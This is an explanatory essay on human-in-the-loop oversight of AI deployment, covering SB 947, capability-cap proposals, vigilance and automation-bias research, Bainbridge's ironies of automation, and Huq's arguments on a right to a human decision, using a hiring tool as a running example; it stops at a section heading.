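# Human-in-the-loop and human-AI teaming as ways of governing AI deployment

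## Regulating how AI is used instead of what it can do

Human-in-the-loop rules regulate how artificial intelligence is used. They leave developers free to build a system but require a person to approve its decisions, monitor it as it runs or be able to stop it. A hospital may let software suggest a diagnosis but leave the final decision to a doctor. A legislature may let employers analyse their staff with software but require a manager to decide who loses a job. In human-AI teaming, a related idea, the person and the system each do part of a task, and the designer tries to make them work well together.

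A rule on use restricts what people may do with an AI system once it is built. Governments could instead set a capability limit, which restricts how powerful a system anyone may build, whatever its use.

### A cap on training and a rule about dismissal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit AI capability. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. The treaty would measure each training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which amounts to a licence to build. Smaller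 runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing AI, even models that took more computation to train than the treaty would allow. The paper estimates that one of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. To enforce the treaty, inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

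Other proposals also limit what AI systems can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of licences, export controls and supply-chain controls that would let governments stop training runs above a critical size. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, put forward a bill that, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Although this requirement applies at deployment,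 it is still a capability limit because it depends on how advanced a system is, not on what a customer plans to use it for.

None of these proposals is law. The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

Rules on use have got further. At the end of September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a group of workplace AI laws that unions had sought (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). One of them is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which its sponsor described as the first such law in the country (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to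 discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the decision (Wiley, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*). The employer must also give the employee written notice afterwards and, on request, a description of the employee's own data used in the decision. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation. An employer's duties under the act depend on how it uses the software, not on how much computing went into training it.

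The two approaches overlap little. Suppose a retailer buys a hiring tool that scores each job application from 0 to 100 and rejects every applicant below 60. If the tool is a small statistical model fitted to a few thousand old applications, its training uses far less than 10^22 FLOP and the treaty would not cover it. If it runs on an existing large language model, the retailer could keep using it. The treaty would matter only if the tool's maker later wanted to switch to a new model whose training exceeded the cap. Even then, it would not affect whether the retailer may reject someone on a score alone.

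A law requiring a person to decide every rejection would bind the retailer at once, whichever model the tool used. But it would not restrict the model itself. The company that trained it could train one a thousand times larger next year and sell it for purposes unrelated to hiring. Those who fear what very capable systems might do, whoever uses them or without anyone controlling them, therefore dispute that rules on use are enough.

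A rule on use also covers only the uses its drafters listed. SB 947's duties of corroboration and notice apply to discipline and dismissal, so the retailer would not owe them to a rejected applicant. It would owe them to employees if it ran its staff records through the same software and dismissed the lowest scorers.

### The terms, applied to the hiring tool

The company that builds the hiring tool is its developer, and the retailer that uses it in its own decisions is the deployer. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, calls these parties "AI solution providers" and "organisations" in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), and notes that some organisations develop their own systems and fill both roles. The distinction matters because the developer knows how the tool works, while the deployer decides who reviews its output, how much time they get and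 what authority they have to disagree with it.

Human oversight, the broadest term, covers any arrangement by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system in use. Someone at the retailer who audits the rejections each quarter and can switch the tool off is exercising human oversight, and so is a recruiter who checks every file.

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. The tool may recommend rejecting an applicant, but the rejection goes out only after a recruiter confirms it. The PDPC's definition is similar. It requires the person to act before the decision takes effect, and the system to provide enough information for them to make an informed choice, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weights, not just a score of 54.

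With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The tool sends out rejections through the day. A recruiter watching on a screen notices that it has begun to reject everyone with a foreign diploma, and halts it. If the recruiter does nothing, the process continues, whereas in the first arrangement it would stop.

With a human over the loop, people set goals and limits and review overall results rather than single decisions. The retailer's head of personnel sets the cut-off score, bars the tool from using age or address, and reviews each month which applicants got through, but she may never see an individual application.

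Official texts define these terms differently, so a drafter who borrows one should check its meaning in the source. The PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms for a supervisor who can take control. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command" approaches. Human-in-command is closest to "over the loop" as defined above, and means the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The guidelines also define "in the loop" more loosely than the PDPC does. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) summarises their definition as requiring that the person be capable of intervening in every decision cycle. A recruiter who could open any file but opens none would meet that definition but not the PDPC's, under which nothing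 happens until she acts.

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that divide a task, depend on each other's work and adjust to each other. In hiring, the tool might extract each applicant's experience and point out gaps, while the recruiter interviews the applicants and corrects what the tool misread. The tool then revises its shortlist, and the recruiter changes her questions to account for its repeated mistakes. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, calls this position "beside the loop". It also warns that "in the loop" is ambiguous until someone specifies which loop. A recruiter may be involved in rejecting an applicant, for example, but have no part in choosing the cut-off of 60, which may affect more people's careers.

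### Where the phrase comes from

Some of this confusion comes from the term's origins in engineering. Anderson and Fort searched old technical publications by hand and found the idea of a human in the loop as early as the 1950s, in work on missile fire control. They suspect that engineers were already using the phrase in speech in the 1940s. The loop was a control loop, in which a machine measures an error, corrects it and measures again, and the human was one part of it. Engineers found the human part troublesome because people adapt, which makes their behaviour hard to put into an equation. Two of the early writers, Birmingham and Taylor, wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". They also thought people could be useful as safety monitors, but treated that as a separate matter. In 1963 Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, described "man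 out of the loop" as one of several catchphrases in circulation.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes three lineages of the phrase that grew from these beginnings. In the first, from aviation and industrial control rooms, the human is an operator who supervises automatic equipment and has to prevent harm when it goes wrong. The second comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where a human must authorise a grave act before a machine carries it out.

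The third belongs to machine learning, and Anderson and Fort find it in regular use from the early 1990s. Here people help train the system by labeling examples and correcting the model's mistakes. If the hiring tool's developer had paid recruiters to mark ten thousand old applications as strong or weak, an engineer could fairly call the result a human-in-the-loop system. Yet once the retailer switched it on, it might reject applicants all day without anyone checking its decisions.

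Only the first two senses concern governance, because only they place a person between a system in use and the people it affects. A buyer or regulator who sees the phrase in a product description should ask which sense the seller intends. The senses can also overlap in one product. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when users approve or refuse an AI system's actions, developers can use those responses as training data. The user's approval is still oversight when it is given, even if the developer later uses the record for machine learning.

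Anderson and Fort draw a harsher conclusion from this history. They argue that engineers designed these terms to treat a person as a component, that the terms can still mean either a component or an overseer, and that using them for ethical purposes is "confusing and counterproductive". They would replace them with a scale of how much people take part in making a technology. That seems too much to ask of legislators who have already built the old terms into guidance, and a text that specifies what must happen before a decision takes effect avoids most of the problem. But their worry about treating people as components is serious, because a recruiter who clicks "confirm" four hundred times a day is in the loop in much the sense that Birmingham and Taylor meant.

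### What the rules are meant to secure

People who ask for a human in the loop want at least four different things from it.

The most obvious aim of human oversight is to reduce errors. A recruiter may notice that a screening tool gave a good applicant a low score because it misread the layout of her CV. A second aim is to give the affected person reasons and a way to appeal. SB 947's notice and data provisions serve this aim for employees who face discipline or dismissal, and they would have some value even if they never changed an outcome. A third is accountability. When a decision turns out to be wrong or unlawful, someone should have to answer for it, and blaming the software or its vendor is not much of an answer. The last aim is to keep work human, so that people use their own judgment and do not take orders from a program. Johnson reports that the California laws limit how AI may be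 used to override and surveil workers as well as to dismiss them, which goes well beyond catching mistakes.

These aims can conflict with each other and with the usual reason for buying the tool, which is to save time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes one such conflict, drawing on Spatola's own research in social psychology. Systems that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them to deliberate, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". He does not report the size of the effect, so a deployer cannot use the article to estimate how much vigilance would be lost for each hour saved. The finding is still a reason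 to distrust early results. The retailer could find that its recruiters clear twice as many applications in the first month and conclude that the arrangement works, even though the reliance that makes them faster also weakens their checking.

The aims themselves can also conflict. If the tool predicts good hires better than the recruiter does, her overrides will on average make the shortlist worse, but an appeal requires that she be able to override. If the law requires reasons, she may write plausible ones for a rejection that she approved only because the score was low. A retailer that wants someone to blame can put her name on every decision without giving her time to make any of them, which provides a kind of accountability at the expense of the other three aims. A legislator therefore has to know which aim comes first, because a rule against wrong rejections needs a test of accuracy,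 while a right of appeal needs a reviewer who can reverse the result.

Research on how people supervise automated machines is the best starting point for designing human oversight of AI, because its findings constrain every later choice. The deployer first chooses which decisions need a person, then whether that person will approve the system's outputs, monitor the system or work alongside it. The deployer then has to test whether the person improves the result, and design the work so that reviewers catch errors. Lawmakers have to write a duty of review that people can't meet just by signing off, and settle who is responsible when review fails. Deployers and lawmakers have to revisit all these questions for AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, because agents act faster than people can check. How well people can supervise agents directly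 affects whether rules on use could ever replace limits on capability.

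## What automation research found about people who supervise machines

### Fitts's list

In 1950, the United States was planning a new air traffic control system, and its Air Navigation Development Board paid ten psychologists to work out what the planners needed to know about the people in it. One question was which jobs should go to people and which to machines. The group's report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Fitts (1951), gave an answer that engineers still call Fitts's list.

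The group concluded that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at quick and powerful responses, repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculation and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once. Some of these entries rested on measurements. The human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. But pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in flight by experimenters took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments.

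Using such a list to give each task to whichever side does it better has several problems. The list goes out of date. Fitts's group wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build later, and a hiring tool that reads CVs already does work that the list reserves for humans. A deeper problem is that the tasks in a job depend on each other. An air traffic controller who plans the traffic knows where the aircraft are because he has been planning it, so he loses that knowledge if a computer takes over the planning. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that dividing work by such a list leaves out how the person will keep her skill and motivation once the machine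 has its share.

Fitts's group saw much of this. They called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert and doubted that a passive watcher could take over well in an emergency. They wanted people's tasks to be active and interesting, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead of the other way round. They noticed that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose his skill at flying by hand. In traffic control centres, they found that new display boards hid the controller's work from his assistant, who stopped learning the job by watching it. A deployer who reads only the list might automate the routine work, keep a person for "judgment", and so create the monitoring job that the group warned against.

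Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected readers to dispute the claim that people monitor machines badly. He wrote in his foreword that experiments could settle the question, and Fitts's group had already drawn on one such experiment.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer a watch went on. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

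Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one step every second. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

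Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments found the same pattern so often that psychologists named it the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, the share of signals that observers detected fell from about 85 per cent to about 75 per cent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to slightly above half. The National Academies chapter reports that at least half of the eventual loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

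In one condition, Mackworth warned participants to expect more signals after an hour, when a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone. Their performance did not improve. A telephone message midway through the watch urging participants to try harder sharply improved their performance, although waiting for the call had made it worse overall. A half-hour break restored performance fully, and feedback on results reduced or removed the decline. Noyes's short history of the subject also lists shorter watches and amphetamines as remedies, though the amphetamines worked only for a while.

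The half-hour figure may not apply directly to a recruiter who checks a hiring tool, because she reads documents and makes a decision on each one, whereas Mackworth's participants watched a pointer. Experiments with more complicated displays gave mixed results. In one study, observers who had to watch three displays at once began to get worse from the first signal. Other studies used between 6 and 36 sources of signals over several hours and found little or no decline, although observers missed many signals throughout. A recruiter may therefore be as poor at catching errors at nine in the morning as at noon, and limiting the length of her shift would not help her catch more of them.

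Two other findings apply more readily to office work. People detect a smaller share of signals, and detect them more slowly, when signals are rare, and a hiring tool's errors become rarer as it improves. People also do worse when the harmless events between signals come faster, as files do in a busier office, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. Signal detection theory, which they borrowed in the early 1960s, separates two explanations. An observer may become worse at telling signals from noise. Or she may see as well as before but demand stronger evidence before she reports anything. The first ability has a standard measure:

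d′ = (average evidence when a signal is present − average evidence when it is absent) ÷ standard deviation

If an observer becomes more reluctant to respond while her ability to tell signals from noise (d′) stays constant, she reports fewer real signals and raises fewer false alarms. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found such a shift towards caution, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a fall in d′. *The vigilance decrement* raises another possibility, that observers stop looking for part of the time.

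The right fix depends on the cause. A recruiter who can no longer tell a misread CV from a properly scored one needs clearer information. But if she has learned from a thousand correct scores that the tool is nearly always right, she may let a file pass despite her doubts, and clearer information will not change that.

### Ten levels, then four stages

Unlike Mackworth's participants, who had no control over the clock, most supervisors share control with a machine, and researchers needed a way to describe how much. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects, introduced a scale of ten levels, from a person working alone to a computer working alone. The table paraphrases the version that became standard, using the retailer's hiring tool as the example.

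| Level | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help. The recruiter decides and acts alone. |
| 2 | Lists every option, such as reject, interview or ask for more information. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few. |
| 4 | Recommends one option. |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the recruiter approves. |
| 6 | Gives the recruiter a limited time to object, then acts. |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs her afterwards. |
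| 8 | Acts, and informs her only if she asks. |
| 9 | Acts, and informs her only in cases that its own program selects. |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to her. |

Level 5 is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, and level 6 is a human-on-the-loop one. The scale helps a drafter distinguish arrangements that the term "human oversight" lumps together. At levels 7 and 8, for example, the recruiter can no longer prevent a rejection, and she can reverse it only if the tool notifies her of it.

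Systems at the same level can give the human very different amounts of information, though. Suppose two retailers both require a recruiter to approve every rejection, which puts both at level 5. At the first, the recruiter reads the application herself and then sees the tool's recommendation. At the second, the tool reads the application and shows the recruiter only a score of 54. Both recruiters have the same legal power, but the second has almost no basis for disagreeing with the tool.

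Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The second retailer has automated the first two stages almost completely, so its recruiter has little real control over the third, despite having authority over it. A law could require human approval at the third stage without addressing this problem.

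Other researchers have criticised these scales. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports complaints that they lack scientific grounding, fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders such as David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply that a level can change from moment to moment, and that designers have to choose some division of control whether or not they like the scale. This defence is persuasive but limited. Designers and legislators need to say who may do what, and the levels let them do so, but the levels do not show how well a person will perform at each one.

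### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that performance tends to disappoint, using examples from chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Her argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks were not chosen to suit people's strengths, and often nobody has thought about what support they require. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

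Operators need practice to take over from an automatic system. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. This skill fades without use, and a former expert who has spent years watching the automatic system may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

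The operator also needs knowledge to work out what has failed. Bainbridge argued that people acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and retain little of what they learn only in a classroom. The first people to supervise a new automatic system have usually done the job by hand, so they have skills that their successors will not have had the chance to learn. A retailer might find that recruiters who spent ten years reading applications before the tool arrived supervise it well, but it couldn't assume the same of recruiters hired afterwards.

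The operator also needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process before taking control. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

Asking operators only to watch and call for help, because taking over is so hard, brings back Mackworth's problem. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot watch effectively for rare faults for longer than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy down numbers without taking them in. In much the same way, people can click "confirm" without taking in what they are confirming.

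Bainbridge's most serious objection would apply even to an operator who never got tired. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then gives a person what Bainbridge called the impossible task of checking them. The computer may weigh more factors than the operator can, and do it faster, so the operator cannot follow each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgment was not good enough, it is hard to see why the operator's judgment should prevail when it differs from the computer's decision.

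This last argument assumes that the person and the computer have the same information and the same goal, which limits how well it applies to offices. A recruiter who telephones an applicant's former employer has information that the tool lacks, and she may have good reason to overrule it even if it scores CVs better than she does. The case for a human reviewer is strongest when she has evidence of her own and weakest when she only skims the same file.

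Bainbridge found a difficulty with most of the available remedies. If the plant is simple and cheap to stop, the system should shut itself down when something goes wrong, but an aircraft in flight cannot do that. Only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. Operators can practise on simulators, but no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. The company can write emergency procedures, but these never cover every case, and it seems odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct.

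She thought the job itself was a bad one, boring but very responsible, with no chance to gain or keep the skills it demanded. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) includes an office version of the same problem. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff then had no easy calls between the difficult ones, and became more stressed and anxious.

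Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and cases she knew, without an experiment of her own. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that the ironies persisted as technology became faster and more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues now apply the ironies to AI agents.

### Measuring the cost when automation fails

By the 1990s psychologists were testing these ideas in the laboratory. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the classic experiment on automation bias. They gave students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had only the gauges, and others also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

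When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. The aid also gave some wrong recommendations, which the gauges contradicted, and students followed these about 65 per cent of the time, against their training. Psychologists call the missed events errors of omission and the wrong recommendations followed errors of commission.

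The participants were students and nobody's life was at risk, so the percentages do not transfer to airline pilots or recruiters. They also describe only the occasions when the aid failed, and an aid that helps the rest of the time could still be worth having. The experiment is important because participants erred even though the correct information was on the screen the whole time. A deployer therefore cannot assume that reviewers will use evidence just because they have access to it. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay on what AI designers can learn from aviation, notes that accident investigators also found early autopilot users making both kinds of error, by accepting what the system did or by failing to act until it alerted them.

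Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied a different problem in 1995. They asked people to make decisions in a car navigation task with help from an expert system, varied how much of the deciding the system did, and then made it fail. Participants who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once they were on their own. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working through decisions to passively receiving answers. The out-of-the-loop problem can therefore appear within a single session, without years of disuse eroding a person's skills.

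The National Academies committee lists other contributors to this problem, including misplaced trust and systems that give poor feedback about what they are doing. It also points out that companies often automate a task so that people can do other things, and people then naturally attend to those things. Leaving part of the task to the person helps her stay aware of the situation, but the committee judges that this is generally not enough to overcome the problem.

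In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see how these problems grow as automation increases. Under normal conditions, more automation improved performance. When the automation failed, people who had been using more of it generally did worse and were less aware of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them. The hiring tool would make that move if it went from pointing out a two-year gap in an applicant's work history to recommending a rejection.

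Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails and how bad the failures are. Suppose automating rejections saves a recruiter five minutes on each application the tool handles correctly, but each wrong rejection she would otherwise have caught takes ten hours to fix. The retailer then saves time only if such rejections stay below about one in 120. This calculation leaves out the harm to the applicant.

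These experiments may not generalize far. Automation researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks. Professional operators have colleagues, years of experience and procedures that laboratory participants lack. Several lines of research agree on the direction of the effect, so it plausibly holds in an office, but these experiments are not a reliable guide to how large it would be there.

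Endsley later concluded from this research that the more reliable an automatic system becomes, and the more of the work it does, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and take over successfully. She called this the automation conundrum. On this view, a system needs a capable supervisor until its remaining failures are rare or mild enough to accept, but improving the system makes it harder for the supervisor to stay capable.

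### What aviation did about it

Airliners rely heavily on automation, yet they are very safe. Their safety record counts against concluding from laboratory studies that human supervision cannot work.

Airlines send pilots to simulators because they don't expect them to stay sharp merely by watching. Instructors there routinely introduce faults, so pilots practise not only flying by hand but also diagnosing problems, which is the ability Bainbridge feared they would lose. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which periods of manual control, mixed into automatic operation, kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. Some systems hand back control automatically, and others let the operator choose when to take it. The few direct comparisons generally favour letting the operator choose, although she may be too busy to do so when it matters.

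Airlines also began training junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. When two airliners collided at Tenerife in 1977, in the deadliest accident in aviation history, junior crew on one of them had been reluctant to challenge their captain, according to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. Speaking up is also useful with an autopilot, because a second person who feels free to ask why the aircraft is turning may catch a mistake the first has accepted.

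Designers have given some of the monitoring to machines, as Fitts's group had proposed. The US Air Force equips fighters with a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns it to the pilot. The National Academies committee says the system has saved several lives but may make pilots complacent. Cockpit displays can also show what the automation is doing and why, but an explanation helps only someone who is already looking at it.

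These measures have not eliminated the problem among pilots. In 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 while the crew was relying on the autopilot. The pilot became disoriented and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet. Aviation's safety record does show that people can supervise automation safely for decades when an industry pays for the conditions that make this possible. But the record has many causes, including better engines and better air traffic control, so it cannot show how much any one of these measures contributes.

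### From the cockpit to the office

An office can copy some of these conditions cheaply. A recruiter can stay in practice by reading one batch of applications each week before she sees the tool's scores. The retailer can train her without an expensive simulator by adding known errors to old applications. It should keep such errors out of her live work, or at least tell her about them, because Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Software can also check the recruiter, for instance by holding back a rejection that she approved without opening the file. Like a co-pilot, a junior recruiter who doubts a score needs a superior who will hear her out.

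Offices have one large advantage over cockpits. A pilot may have seconds to understand a failure, but a hiring decision can usually wait until tomorrow, and the retailer can switch the tool off without causing a crash. This removes much of what makes taking over so difficult in a cockpit. Bainbridge concluded that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A deployer loses this advantage if it sets a quota of sixty files an hour.

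Pilots find out quickly whether they were right, because the aircraft responds within seconds and they know the outcome by the end of the flight. A recruiter almost never learns that someone she rejected would have been excellent. She lacks the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers, so she can repeat the same mistake for years without noticing.

Pilots also have instruments that measure height and speed independently of the autopilot's decisions, and the students in Skitka's study could have checked their gauges. A recruiter may have only the CV that the tool has already read, or the tool's summary of it, and has no comparable instrument to show whether an applicant would have been good at the job.

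The failures also differ in how easy they are to see. Someone watching an aircraft can see that it is losing height. A hiring tool that marks down foreign diplomas may give every applicant a plausible score, so a careful reviewer who takes one file at a time could approve them all. The pattern emerges only when someone compares hundreds of applicants.

Pilots also have more reason than recruiters to supervise automation carefully. A pilot is in danger along with her passengers, and regulators require airlines to train and test her before she may fly. A recruiter loses nothing when she wrongly rejects an applicant, and practice and careful review take up some of the hours the retailer hoped to save. Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. A buyer who chose a tool for its reliability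 is unlikely to have budgeted for this training.

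## Deciding which decisions a person must make

A deployer should settle whether a decision needs a person before working out what that person will do, because supervision catches few mistakes unless the deployer pays to do it well. The deployer can require a person to make or approve the decision, let the system decide alone, or not use AI for it.

Requiring a person to make a decision can do harm, even when it seems safer. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for predicting which of its water pipes were defective. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people judge which pipes were likely to be defective, and they found defective ones at a far lower rate.

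### Huq's case against a general right

The Flint story comes from Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that people should not have a legal right to have a human decide their case. He concentrates on decisions by the state, such as bail and welfare, where such a right should be easiest to defend. People choose the data and the goal of every machine-learning system, so some human involvement is always present. He therefore argues that the right would add something only if a person used judgment after the system had classified a particular individual.

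Huq argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that either could do, which challenges the usual reason for wanting human judgment, fear of error. In one study of domestic violence cases, letting an algorithm guide release decisions could have halved repeat offending among those released, from 20 to 10 per cent. Adding a human reviewer does not reliably remove the remaining mistakes. When probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool, the predictions became less accurate overall. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple paper-based algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some courts almost doubled.

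Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee investigated and found the mistake. Huq replies that a right of review would also attract people whom the system had correctly refused, and that who appeals might depend more on wealth or education than on the merit of the case. A reviewer who cannot tell wrong refusals from correct ones will reverse some of both. He would rather the agency fixed its records, which would also help people who never appeal.

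Letting applicants appeal to a human reviewer can reduce or increase the number of wrong decisions, depending on how accurate the reviewer is. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of those 50 appeal, as do 200 of the 950 who were correctly refused. A reviewer who decides 80 per cent of appeals correctly will fix 32 errors but make 40 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 58. A reviewer who decides 98 per cent correctly will fix about 39 and make 4, reducing the total to about 15.

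Probation officers trying to forecast crime resemble reviewers who reassess the same file. Taylor needed only a reviewer who could check a disputed fact, because documents can show whether a database has confused one person with another. Huq's evidence therefore counts heavily against the first kind of review but much less against the second. He accepts that individual reviews can help diagnose a faulty system, but prefers audits. But audits mainly find the faults their designers thought to look for, and complaints reveal others. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. An agency could grant that right and still let the system decide first.

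Dignity is a weaker reason to require a human decision than it seems. Huq points out that a hurried official may rank an applicant in minutes, air her failings in public and dislike her for bad reasons. Some people prefer to confide in software because they don't feel judged by it. Solove and Matsumi object to such arguments in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023). They hold that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that the flaws of human judgment don't by themselves justify handing decisions to machines. Both positions can be right about different applicants. If some people find the official humiliating and others the machine, respect for them is a reason to offer a choice rather than impose either.

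Another argument is that the state should treat each person as an individual rather than as a member of a statistical group. Huq replies that software can use facts about an individual, and that people generalise too. Where a rule lists the relevant facts in advance, an applicant's other circumstances make no difference anyway. But he concedes one important distinction, which he illustrates with a screensaver that is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If it had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

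The owner's kind of evidence is adequate for a forecast but a bad basis for blame. An employer that dismissed a cashier for theft because people on his shift often steal would dismiss him whether or not he had stolen anything, so the threat of dismissal would not deter him. Huq regards deterrence as the state's concern and not the individual's. That seems to overlook the honest cashier, who has an obvious complaint if nothing he does can save his job. Still, he needs evidence about his own conduct, which a camera might supply as well as a manager could.

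Accountability, which is not among Huq's main grounds, doesn't require a human decision, because a legislature can make an organisation responsible for whatever its software does.

Huq would not use machines where nothing measurable corresponds to what the decision-maker wants to know, as critics say of software that scores teachers, or where the decision involves moral judgment. For other decisions he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would at least rule out flawed training data and performance below industry standards. But by his own account many of the tools that governments use are badly flawed, so a person refused on the basis of one today gets neither a well-calibrated decision nor human review. His argument defeats a universal right to a human decision, but it leaves room for a duty of human review in particular settings.

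### Article 22 and the word "solely"

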